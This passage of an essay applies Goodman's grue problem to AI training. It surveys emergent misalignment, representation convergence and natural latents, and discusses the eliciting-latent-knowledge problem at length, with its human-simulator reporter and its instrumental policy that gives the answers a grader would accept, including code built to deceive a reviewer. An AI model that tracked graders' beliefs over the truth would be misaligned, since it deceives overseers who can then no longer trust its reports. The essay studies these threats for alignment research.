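*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) attributes many such surprises to patterns in the training data that the developers didn't mean to include. This explanation doesn't assume that the model prefers ready-made traits. In one test, models trained on examples of rejecting false claims began to reject true ones too. Removing some of those examples, or adding others in which the model accepted true claims, reduced the problem. On this view, the examples of bad medical advice may have shared some feature besides their subject, and the model may have learned that feature instead.

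This explanation is probably right in some cases, and it gives developers a pattern to look for and correct. But it can't be the whole explanation. RoBERTa models with different amounts of pretraining learned different rules from the same sentences, so the sentences alone didn't determine the rule. For emergent misalignment, training models with different pretraining on the same bad advice would help separate the two explanations.

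*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more mechanical account. A network stores more features than it has separate directions for, so the features overlap. Fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours, some of which may be harmful. On this account, a general trait can spread because it lies near the feature being trained, even if it isn't the simplest description of the data. Pretraining still matters because it determines where most of the features lie.

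Each account should let us predict what a dataset will do to a model, but people are not yet good at this. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. When machine learning researchers were asked to pick out a behaviour that the data would cause, on a sample of 64 of these datasets, they were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, and a leading language model was right in 86%.

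The search looked for surprising cases, so people would presumably do better on ordinary data. The result still makes it doubtful that the rules a pretrained model learns most easily are the ones that seem simplest to someone reading the examples in English. The language model's higher score suggests that the order from easiest to hardest is not random, and that models may be better than people at identifying it.

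## Whether one language is privileged, and whether networks learn it

Language models from different developers easily learn much the same rules. This may be only because they train on similar text, but they could also be learning a vocabulary that is better suited to prediction than its rivals. Goodman showed that the form of the definitions doesn't favour green over grue, but something else might, such as how people have used the words, how the world is structured, which things resemble one another, or what very different learners agree on.

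All of these give some reason to reject grue, but much less reason to reject a rule such as "give the answer the grader would accept".

### Past use

Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, to make predictions. When two generalizations fit the evidence but conflict, we should reject the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. "Grue" is much less entrenched than "green" because people have often predicted that something will be green but hardly ever that it will be grue.

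Entrenchment can also supply a reference language. An efficient code gives short codewords to predicates that people use often. A predicate that makes up a share p of all uses gets a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits. A preference for short descriptions then favours one predicate over another by the ratio of their frequencies. If people have used "green" in predictions 100,000 times as often as "grue", the odds for green are 100,000 to one.

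The philosopher Cameron Buckner notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this history might itself be an accident. Scorzato adds that it is unclear how to count past uses, for example whether an experiment that someone repeats at home thousands of times a day counts for more than one that took physicists at CERN twenty years to prepare. Entrenchment can also favour the wrong theory. An old theory with many special corrections is better entrenched than a new one that is simple and accurate, but scientists choose the new one.

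A language model's pretraining text is a very large record of how people use predicates. Predicates that switch at an arbitrary date are rare in it, so they should need relatively long codes. But text is also full of phrases like "most people think" and "the accepted answer". Suppose that statements of what is true are four times as common as statements of what people believe. A code based on those frequencies favours truth by only four to one, or two bits. If the learner expects one label in a hundred to be wrong, a single question on which the grader's mistake became the label favours the grader-tracking rule by 99 to one. Entrenchment therefore protects well against grue but poorly against a common concept that the trainers didn't intend.

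### Natural kinds and natural properties

W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that the entrenchment of "green" was no accident. As Buckner describes the argument, evolution shaped our senses to respond to some properties because tracking them helped our ancestors survive. Our sense of similarity is supposed to approximate *natural kinds*, which are groupings, such as gold or tigers, whose members share many further properties.

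One objection is that natural selection has only acted on creatures before *t*. An ancestor whose colour vision was going to switch in 2030 would have had just as many descendants as its neighbours. The best reply is probably that a clock in the visual system takes resources to build and maintain, so selection would tend to remove it if it brought no benefit. This reply again relies on a preference for simplicity, but in an organism's body rather than in the wording of a rule.

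David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are objectively natural, regardless of which things people find similar. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, perhaps mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in those terms. On this view, the language of fundamental physics is privileged. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* expresses a similar attitude, that we shouldn't be surprised when our predictions fail if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world".

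It is hard to tell which concepts are natural before the predictions fail. Scorzato doubts that anyone can explain why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except by pointing out that our best theories use it. But then naturalness can't help us choose the theories. He also notes that one can build an implausible theory entirely from natural kinds by adding a long list of exceptions to a crude law. The children's subtraction shortcut likewise uses ordinary concepts and is still wrong.

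Lewis's language doesn't clearly make truth simpler to define than the grader's opinion either. Defining "the correct answer" or "the answer the grader would accept" in terms of mass and charge would take an enormous number of words, and nobody knows which definition would be longer.

Pretraining could partly do for a network what evolution did for us, because it rewards features that help predict a huge variety of text, including text about subjects that are hard for most people. But evolution selected against mistakes about poisonous berries whatever anyone believed about them, whereas a text predictor improves by anticipating what the writer wrote. If most writers share a mistake, the model lowers its loss by predicting that mistake. Facts still help, because competent writers often state them, and some text records things that nobody's opinion settled, such as program outputs or experimental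 results. Pretraining therefore encourages a model to represent both what is true and what people believe, but where these differ, ordinary text mostly rewards predicting what people believe.

### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that projectible, or natural, properties are convex regions of a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are ways in which things can be alike, such as hue, brightness and size. A region is *convex* if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Green is an example, because every shade between two shades of green is also green.

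To test whether grue is convex, we can add the time of first examination as a dimension. A green emerald first examined a year before *t* and a blue one first examined a year after *t* are both grue. A turquoise stone first examined at *t* lies halfway between them and isn't grue, so grue isn't convex.

*The Conceptual VAE* (2022) reports that Gärdenfors supported convexity with evidence from cognitive experiments, including how people divide up colours and how easily they learn convex regions. But whether grue is convex depends on the choice of space. A grue speaker could replace the hue axis with one that runs from grue to bleen, which would make grue a continuous band and split green in two at *t*.

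The earlier example with two inputs shows the same thing. If the axes are x₁ and x₂, the intended rule x₁ gives 1 on half of the plane, which is a convex region. The grue-like rule z = x₁x₂ gives 1 on two opposite quarters, which do not form a convex region. If the axes are z and x₂, the grue-like rule's region is convex and the intended rule's is not. If the axes are x₁ and z, both regions are convex. Gärdenfors can reply that human perception fixes the axes, but then convexity depends on Quine's answer and has the same problems.

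In a network, we can at least inspect the space, because its axes are the activities of the network's units. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) applies the convexity idea to these spaces. But at the last layer, a typical classifier's answers form convex regions whatever rule it has learned, grue-like or not. The classifier gives each answer a score that is a weighted sum of the last layer's activities, and picks the answer with the highest score. If one answer has the highest score at two points, it also has the highest score everywhere on the line between them. Convexity at an earlier layer would be more informative, but it would mainly indicate that the network can use the property easily, not that the trainers wanted it to.

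### What instruments can measure

Scorzato keeps Gärdenfors's idea but applies it only to measurements. He begins with a trick that makes any theory look simple, which is to collect all its laws into one symbol, Ξ, and state the theory as Ξ = 0. Every theory then has one very short law, so counting hypotheses or symbols doesn't show which theory is simpler. Grue is a milder version of the same trick. Scorzato's solution relies on the fact that we can't directly measure everything we can name.

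He requires a single direct measurement to give a central value and a convex range of error. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 degrees, but one reading can't be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose a gemmologist first examines a green emerald within a second of *t*, and the clock isn't accurate enough to show whether it was before or after. The result is one small box in terms of colour and time, but two separate boxes in terms of grue and bleen, because the emerald is grue if the examination came just before *t* and bleen if it came just after. So the gemmologist measured colour and time directly, and grue only indirectly.

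Thorn and Schurz's Tamara seemed to have a detector that measured grue directly, but it was a colour detector joined to a clock. Scorzato says that someone designing a direct grue detector has two options. The detector can report a wider range of error, which makes the theory less accurate, or the designer can propose new physical laws with a new measurable quantity, which makes the theory longer. The new quantity can't replace colour, because some objects stay green across *t* and the theory has to describe them too.

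With this restriction, Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory M as

C(M) = min length[P(M′)], over all M′ equivalent to M.

P(M′) is the list of assumptions in the formulation M′. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The equation Ξ = 0 generally doesn't count as a formulation of the original theory, because nobody can measure Ξ with the required precision and a convex range of error. The minimum is taken over every language, so nobody has to choose one. The invariance theorem only limits how much length can differ between two languages, whereas this definition is meant to remove the difference.

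Scorzato applies the definition to the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. One could shorten the theory by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, and assuming that Ξ-people rarely lie. But using this word throughout science would require every survey, whatever its subject, to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld. Grue has the same practical problem long after *t*, since nobody can tell whether a green emerald is grue without a record of when someone first examined it.

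Scorzato's approach breaks the symmetry between green and grue more convincingly than entrenchment does, but it relies on the laws of physics to determine which detectors are possible, and physicists established those laws by induction. Scorzato can accept this because he wants to describe how scientists choose theories, not to prove that their choices will succeed.

Scorzato's proposal is less helpful for hard questions. The grader's verdict can be measured very directly, since the grader presses one button or another. The truth of an answer to a hard question may be impossible to measure directly, like the wave function of a quark. Scorzato allows theories to include such quantities, but the assumptions about them add to the theory's length. So a theory that explains the training labels by the grader's verdicts may well be simpler than one that explains them by the truth.

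### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If learners with different data and designs arrived at the same concepts, it would be strange to call those concepts arbitrary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become larger and more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text.

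Researchers can test the hypothesis by giving a vision model 1,024 pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they find the ten others that are closest to it inside each model, and count how many of these neighbours the two models share. Unrelated models would share about 1% of them (10/1,023).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some other measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations being compared have nothing in common. Larger models have more internal dimensions, which creates chance similarities. They also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, more layers mean more chances to find a good one. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so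 that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole calculation, and counted only similarity above what shuffled captions typically produced.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the items, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the weaker hypothesis that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

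In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. So they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the items with the shortest possible total length of links, then compares two models by the links they share. This measure also rose with capability, and its correlation with shared neighbours across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

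They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link when the models disagreed about its length. When a 7% disagreement halved the credit, similarity fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for links. When a 0.7% disagreement halved it, both fell below 6%. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but this one also weakened the rise in similarity with capability. So the convergence is real and not only local, but the models agree mostly on which things are related, and much less on how strongly.

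A rule based on a stronger internal signal needs smaller weights, so signal strength affects which of two rules a model learns. Two models can therefore place the same ordinary pictures and captions near each other but learn different rules from easy questions. Even when models learn the same rule, as in the Redwood Research project, it isn't always the intended one.

The hypothesis also predicts that models will become more like human brains as they become more capable, since brains represent the same reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares language models with brain data to test this, and *The Platonic Brain* (2026) extends the question to models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A close match would be good evidence that networks and people share concepts, but people have concepts of both truth and opinion, so the match would not show which of the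 two a network uses when it generalizes.

For Gröger and colleagues, the main open question is why neighbourhoods converge when overall geometry doesn't. Prediction might cause the convergence, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) investigates this in networks that learn to predict the consequences of actions.

### When translation is guaranteed

Experiments can show that two models' concepts happen to match. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when concepts have to match. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observable data but explain the data with different hidden variables, or *latents*. For example, a coin's bias is a latent that explains a run of tosses, though nobody observes it directly. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's, so that anyone who knows the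 other agent's latent can work out the first agent's.

Two conditions are enough. Divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂.

- *Redundancy*: one can work out the first agent's latent, A, from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.
- *Mediation*: once we know the second agent's latent, B, the two parts are independent, so X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.

To prove the exact case, we hold B fixed. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But we can calculate A from either, so A is independent of itself. That is possible only if A has a single value, so B determines A.

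A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. If each agent has one for the same two parts of the data, translation works in both directions. The coin's bias is approximately a natural latent for two long runs of tosses, since we can estimate it well from either run and the runs are independent once we know it. The theorems in *Natural Latents* also apply, with some error, when the conditions are only approximately met.

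This is a stronger guarantee than shared neighbours can give, and it does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. But it assumes that the agents already make the same predictions. A learner that projects green and one that projects grue disagree about emeralds after *t*, and *f* and *g* disagree about hard questions. The theorem implies that two agents who agree can understand each other, but it does not determine which predictions they should agree on.

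A shared belief can also be a natural latent. Suppose we divide a large collection of web pages from one community into two halves. We can learn what the community believes from either half, and given those beliefs, the halves may be nearly independent. If the writers are reliable, we can also recover the truth from either half. If they share a mistake, we can still recover the mistake from either half, but perhaps not the truth. The conditions then guarantee a translation of what the community believes, when we wanted a translation of what is true.

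### Features that people can't see

Networks may share concepts with each other that people don't have. Buckner calls his version of Goodman's problem the "deeper riddle" because it concerns features that predict well but that people can't perceive or understand. His evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to fool a network. In one case, a change too small for people to notice made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

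An altered image that fools one network often fools others too, and even gets the same wrong label from them. This is hard to explain if such errors come from noise that one particular network memorised, as researchers first thought. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained only on adversarial images could classify ordinary new images well. When they removed the features responsible for the errors from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. So the features carried real information, and networks with different designs were learning the same ones, even though people don't use them.

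Quine's argument from evolution gives us some reason to trust the similarities we notice, but no reason to think they are the only projectible ones. Buckner suggests that projectible features we don't notice might explain why networks predict protein folding so well. He compares these features to the colours that some birds can see and most people can't. The extra colours are real, and a scientist who ignored them might fail to understand a mating display.

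A feature can also be predictive without being part of what we want to study. A lens flare in a photograph helps to locate the sun, but the camera produces it as much as the scene does. Buckner calls such features *artifacts*. A rule that relied on lens flares could work on every photograph taken with one lens and fail on those taken with another. It would then be a grue-like rule, with a change of lens in place of a date.

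Buckner recommends distinguishing artifacts from real features by finding out which design choices produce the artifacts, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and testing whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world. The second test is a careful version of the argument from convergence. It requires networks that differ in the design choices that could produce the artifact, since networks that share those choices can also share the artifact.

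He also describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed what labels networks would give to adversarial images, including some that looked like nonsense. People did much better than chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks capture what a thing looks like to people but can't distinguish that from what the thing is. People can easily recognise the unintended feature in this case, which makes it more like the grader-tracking rule than like grue.

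### How human-like the concepts have to be

Perhaps a model can be safe without having exactly our concepts. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives and that superintelligent systems with such drives would cause disaster. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be strange, but he doubts that disaster would follow.

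He points out that a model has access to human concepts early on, because pretraining text is full of ideas such as honesty and helpfulness. Evolution couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, since until recently nobody had the concept. A model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but training is more likely to instill that motivation if the model already has the concept.

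Carlsmith also argues that an AI system's values might have to be exactly right if we wanted it to optimise the whole future without correction. We can instead aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist being shut down. The concepts of such a system only need to produce safe behaviour on the inputs it will actually meet. Image classifiers, for example, can be reliable enough on ordinary new images even though they make mistakes no person would make on adversarial ones.

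In a talk based on the essay, Carlsmith imagines a "shmonest" person, who is not quite honest and refuses a slightly different set of actions than an honest person would. That may be fine, since people's ideas of honesty differ a little. He is more worried about a system that searches for the most honest action possible, because a hard search tends to find cases where two similar concepts give different answers. He hopes a system would instead use the concept to filter out bad actions. He thinks strange concepts would still make it harder for people to predict what a model will do, and he finds relying on very capable systems with alien motives alarming.

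Carlsmith's argument is good against the demand for perfect concepts, but it works best when the errors are scattered. Suppose a shmonest model answers a random 1% of questions wrongly. If people check 300 answers, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A grader-tracking model could also be wrong on 1% of questions, but the checkers would be wrong on the same ones, so they would find no errors. Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument assumes good behaviour in training, and that this is hard to ensure once people can no longer evaluate what a model does.

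More human-like concepts wouldn't help here, because "what people believe" is as human a concept as "true". It is also common in text, useful for prediction and probably easy to translate between models, so an argument that rules out arbitrary predicates rules out neither concept. The labels on easy questions fit both, and a model can't learn from the structure of the world which one its trainers meant, because that is a fact about the trainers.

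## When the unintended rule is to say what the grader would say

The hardest grue-like rule to exclude is "give the answer the grader would accept", because it contains no condition that a preference for simple rules could penalize.

A rule like "answer correctly unless the year is 2022, and then say 'banana'" is much less of a problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it aside in a footnote to *Eliciting latent knowledge* because they expect realistic *regularization* to deal with it. Regularization is any penalty or restriction that pushes training towards simpler solutions. They focus mostly on a model that says what a person would conclude, and they don't find a penalty that rules out such a model in every case.

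### The intended and the instrumental policy

Suppose developers train one AI system both to make money and to answer questions about the world. The system buys a company's shares because the pattern of the executives' recent meetings suggests a merger. If the developers ask what will happen to the company, they want to hear about the merger. But people can't reliably answer questions like that themselves, so the developers train the system only on questions that people can answer.

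In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher at the Alignment Research Center, used the term *intended policy* for what developers hope a system will do, which is to answer questions honestly and as well as it can. A system following the alternative, the *instrumental policy*, gives whatever answers get a low training loss, for example by predicting what a person would say. If the developers change how they score answers, such a system gives whatever scores well under the new method, so a new loss function doesn't remove the problem by itself.

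Many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect capable models to learn the intended policy because they think it is simpler. They argue that the system must already represent the likely merger in some form, or it wouldn't have bought the shares, so it only has to put that into words to answer honestly. Predicting a person's answer looks like extra work, because the system has to infer what somebody with less information would think.

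Christiano gave two reasons for doubt. One is that people make predictable mistakes, which favour the instrumental policy because it copies them.

A simplicity preference can outweigh only a few such mistakes. Suppose honest answering is 20 bits shorter than the instrumental policy, which makes it about a million times as probable before training, and the learner assigns each label a 1% chance of being wrong. Each predictable mistake then multiplies the odds for the instrumental policy by 99. Three mistakes multiply them by about 970,000, which leaves honest answering slightly more probable, but a fourth makes it much less probable. In a training set of 10,000 questions, four mistakes is an error rate of 0.04%.

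Exact wording causes a similar difficulty. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, so a model that has to reproduce the label word for word must predict which phrasing a person would choose. Developers can avoid this by comparing pairs of answers and penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than the other. Christiano and colleagues think that measures like this, along with careful labelling, could make errors rare enough, so they focus on the case with no errors, where the instrumental policy still fits the data perfectly.

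Christiano's other reason was that a system may already contain a model of people, because it needs one to make money or predict text. In one of his illustrations, the system's world model takes a trillion bits. Adding the instrumental policy takes only 1,000 more, since it only has to find the part of the world model that predicts which answers people will put in the training set. Adding the intended policy takes 10,000 more, because it needs rules for expressing the system's concepts in ordinary language. The 9,000-bit difference is a tiny fraction of the total, but it makes the instrumental policy 2^9,000 times as probable as the intended one.

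These are conditional description lengths, measured with the world model already given. Predicting a person's answer from scratch is a lot of work, but the optimists' argument overlooks that a system trained to predict people has already learned most of what this requires. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano, identifies many problems with one of his proposals for removing this advantage, and patches for some of them. Developers could also try to keep the system from learning about people at all, but that would be very difficult in practice, and the part of the system that answers questions might still build its own model of the graders.

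### A vault, a camera and two reporters

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary vault to study the problem. An AI system controls the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

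Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the video couldn't tell. But the predictor must represent the trick in some form, or it couldn't have predicted that the video would still show a diamond.

The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases where a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI may tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways.

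At least two reporters would get all of these questions right. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents as true. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and outputs what a person would conclude from them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the more general name *evaluation simulator*, because the grader doesn't have to be a person.

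We can write the two reporters as formulas. Let ω be the video and the actions, and let P be a person's model of the world, which gives the probability P(s | ω) of each state *s* after the person has seen ω. Let P′ be the predictor's model, which describes the world in its own states s′. Let *c* be the map that turns a description in the predictor's terms into one in human terms, and let A(q, ·) be the answer to question *q* that one can read off a description in human terms. Then

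human simulator: A(q, P(s | ω))

direct translator: A(q, c(P′(s′ | ω))).

For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point (x, y, z) in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". To answer a question about the diamond, *c* searches the points for the diamond, then checks which description fits its location. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a picture, the direct translator outputs that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator outputs that it is in the vault.

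Better labels can rule out a reporter that simulates a particular person. Suppose the vault's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. An operator tampers with the camera using weakness 9 and labels the case truthfully. A second person who watches the video thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened, so a reporter that simulates the second person gets this case wrong.

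But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, answers correctly. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors no person knows. The better labels have raised τ, the difficulty beyond which the rules can give different answers, but haven't removed it.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen when AI assistants help people label harder cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of 197 proposals for solving the problem, makes a related point about training on labels from a series of better and better evaluators. The model might learn to simulate an evaluator who is better than all of them but still fallible.

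### The map against the human model

Both formulas contain A, and the predictor already supplies P′. The direct translator therefore needs *c*, and the human simulator needs P together with a way of drawing conclusions from it. A learner that halves a rule's probability for every extra bit favours the direct translator by

2^(L(P) − L(c)),

where L(P) includes the method of drawing conclusions. Human knowledge is a large body of connected facts, while *c* only has to say how each human concept appears in the predictor. A penalty on complexity therefore seems to favour honesty.

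Christiano and colleagues reply that L(P) stays the same however large the predictor becomes, but L(c) may not. As an invented example, suppose a person's model has 1,000 concepts, and writing down the model and the method of drawing conclusions takes 50,000 bits. The predictor consists of many small units, and *c* has to list the units that make up each human concept. Picking one unit out of N takes log₂ N bits.

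| Units in the predictor | Units per human concept | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 1 | 10,000 bits | 50,000 bits |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 2 | 40,000 bits | 50,000 bits |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 10 | 300,000 bits | 50,000 bits |

In the last row, for example, each of the 1,000 concepts needs ten 30-bit addresses. The complexity penalty favours the direct translator by 40,000 bits in the smallest predictor and the human simulator by 250,000 bits in the largest.

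The direct translator becomes the longer rule when human concepts are spread over many of the predictor's units. The predictor's size alone does not cause this reversal. If each concept still corresponded to one unit in the largest predictor, the direct translator would need only 30,000 bits and would remain the shorter rule.

Developers could shorten the direct translator by training a reporter to answer only one question. If a question about the diamond involves five concepts, the direct translator in the largest predictor needs only 1,500 bits. The human simulator may still need all 50,000, because a person might use almost anything they know to decide whether the diamond is safe. The simulator would then be shorter only if each concept took more than 10,000 bits to translate. A trustworthy answer to one question could also help with others, since developers could require a more general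 reporter to give the same answer to that question.

This raises the threshold considerably, but Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complicated the translation of a single concept can become. Their worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

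In their example, the predictor represents every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid. People explain these counts with objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. For each object, the direct translator has to contain the pattern of cells that makes it up, and the pattern's length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator only needs a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly.

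To use invented numbers, suppose an object fills a square of 100 by 100 cells. Specifying its exact pattern can take up to 10,000 bits, one for each cell, while "about 3,000 live cells, moving diagonally at speed 1" takes perhaps a few dozen. The rules of the grid fit in one sentence, so a predictor can have very simple laws and still need a long translation.

We also have reason to expect P to be fairly short, because people presumably learned about the world partly by looking for simple patterns that predict what they observe, which would tend to keep their model compact. Nothing comparable keeps the map between two separately learned models short.

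None of this shows that human simulators are likely. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can find any plausible case in which it fails, even an unrealistic one. They say the example of ever lower levels of physics is not particularly realistic, and they find it plausible that training on easy questions would work. Many of the replies in the *ELK prize results* also start by assuming that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. The complexity argument therefore replaces a vague hope about honesty with the question of whether, for a particular model, the map or the model of the grader is longer.

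### When the concepts don't match

The length of *c* depends on *ontology mismatch*, the difference between the concepts a model uses and those people use. A predictor might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects. It might also predict social trends from regularities that don't involve what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which much of what a model computes corresponds to no concept people would recognise.

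Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions with clear answers. There can be a right answer to whether the diamond is in the room even with a severe mismatch, but other cases are less clear. Suppose a model represents viruses, and the people asking the questions believe that bad air, or miasma, causes disease. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if ten guests fall ill from an infection after a party, the model should answer that miasma was present, because "miasma" is the questioners' word for whatever produces outbreaks like this. If somebody poisoned all ten, it should answer no, even though the questioners might not be able to tell the difference. The map *c* has to include distinctions like this for every concept that people ask about.

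Today's language models may be much easier to translate than the worst case, because they learn from human text and can already put much of what they represent into words. The evidence that networks share concepts also supports this. These factors shorten *c*, but training on human text also shortens the description of the human simulator.

Models might also become honest early and stay honest. A small model may be easy to translate, so training might give it a direct translator. If developers then enlarge the model gradually, each small change should require only a small update to the translator, while switching to a human simulator would require adding an entire model of people at once.

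The Alignment Research Center replies that a model may acquire a second way of representing the world while still using the first. Suppose the model once predicted the Game of Life in terms of moving objects, and now bases 1% of its prediction on individual cells. Its predictions barely change, but the reporter needs a complete new map for the cells. With the invented figures in the last row of the table, that map would take 300,000 bits, while a human simulator would take 50,000. Training might then produce a reporter that translates knowledge held in the old form but simulates people for knowledge held in the new one, and this reporter could pass many tests of honesty before failing one.

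This reply depends on the new representation appearing without useful intermediate stages. If the model itself has to convert between objects and cells to make good predictions, the reporter could reuse that conversion. The Alignment Research Center answers by supposing that improving the new way of predicting would help the model more than learning to convert would. That is possible, but it is another pessimistic assumption, and how often it holds in real networks is an empirical question.

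### Penalising computation time

A rule can have a short description and still take a long time to run. To answer even a simple question, the human simulator has to work out everything relevant that a person would conclude from the video. The direct translator can often look up the answer, because the predictor has already done the hard reasoning. A penalty on the reporter's computation time might therefore favour the direct translator even where a penalty on complexity doesn't.

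Suppose a question depends on 20 yes-or-no facts in the person's model, and the simulator checks every combination, which takes 2^20 (about a million) steps. A direct translator that reads 1,000 units of the predictor needs about a thousand steps, so the time penalty favours the translator. But if the predictor has 10^13 units and one in a million is relevant to the question, the translator has to read ten million units, and the simulator is about ten times as fast.

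Harder questions would change the result again. With 40 yes-or-no facts, the simulator needs about a trillion steps, while the translator still needs ten million. The time penalty therefore works better if the training questions require difficult reasoning. But developers choose training questions because people can answer them confidently, and a simulated person often won't have to think for long about such questions.

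Some hard questions won't help, either. If the video shows an encrypted message, a simulator could take an impossibly long time to work out the original text, but the predictor probably can't decrypt it either, so the direct translator has no answer to look up. The developers need questions that the predictor has already solved, that would take a simulated person a long time to answer, and that somebody can still label correctly. An operator who knows what they did to the vault might be able to provide some. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever dataset would give the direct translator a large enough advantage, and they consider this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

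A refinement is to also count the time the predictor spends computing whatever the reporter reads. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond. The human simulator may have to wait for the whole predicted video, because something near the end could reveal the theft, such as a rip in a fake picture the robber put over the camera.

But sometimes the predictor can predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true. For example, a very competent robber might tamper with the camera first, then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. When the robber tampers with the camera, the predictor can't yet predict whether the theft will succeed, but it may already be able to predict that people will go on believing the diamond is safe.

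A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds good evidence either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. On the training questions, belief and truth agree, so this shortcut never gives a wrong answer. If it saves time on even some of them, the penalty favours it over strict honesty. The shortcut then fails in cases like the robber's theft, where people believe the diamond is safe but it isn't.

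The penalty may still have helped, because a reporter with this shortcut searches for evidence about the diamond itself and so may also contain a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues hope that one could extract it, possibly with imitative generalization, a method for finding knowledge in a form people can use.

### What Friedl and colleagues proved

Five years later, Friedl and colleagues stated the problem mathematically. They describe the world with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are facts about the environment, one is the model's answer D, and one is its reward U. The grader can directly observe only some of the facts.

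Friedl and colleagues distinguish truth from honesty. If a question is about variable Y, an answer D = y is *truthful* if Y has the value y. It is *honest* if y is the most probable value according to the model's picture of the world, given what it has observed. A football referee whose assistants are right 99% of the time can honestly give a wrong decision because one of them made a mistake. They prove that, under some technical conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. Rewarding true answers is therefore a reasonable way to encourage honesty, provided the grader can recognise which answers are true.

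Next they add a grader, E, and give the model a reward of 1 when its answer matches E's best guess and 0 otherwise. They call a model *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it gets the highest possible expected reward in each one.

Their example is a model that learns to say whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. The engineer labels all the training code correctly but would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive a reviewer. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say whether the engineer would call it correct" therefore give the same answers in training but differ on the deceptive code.

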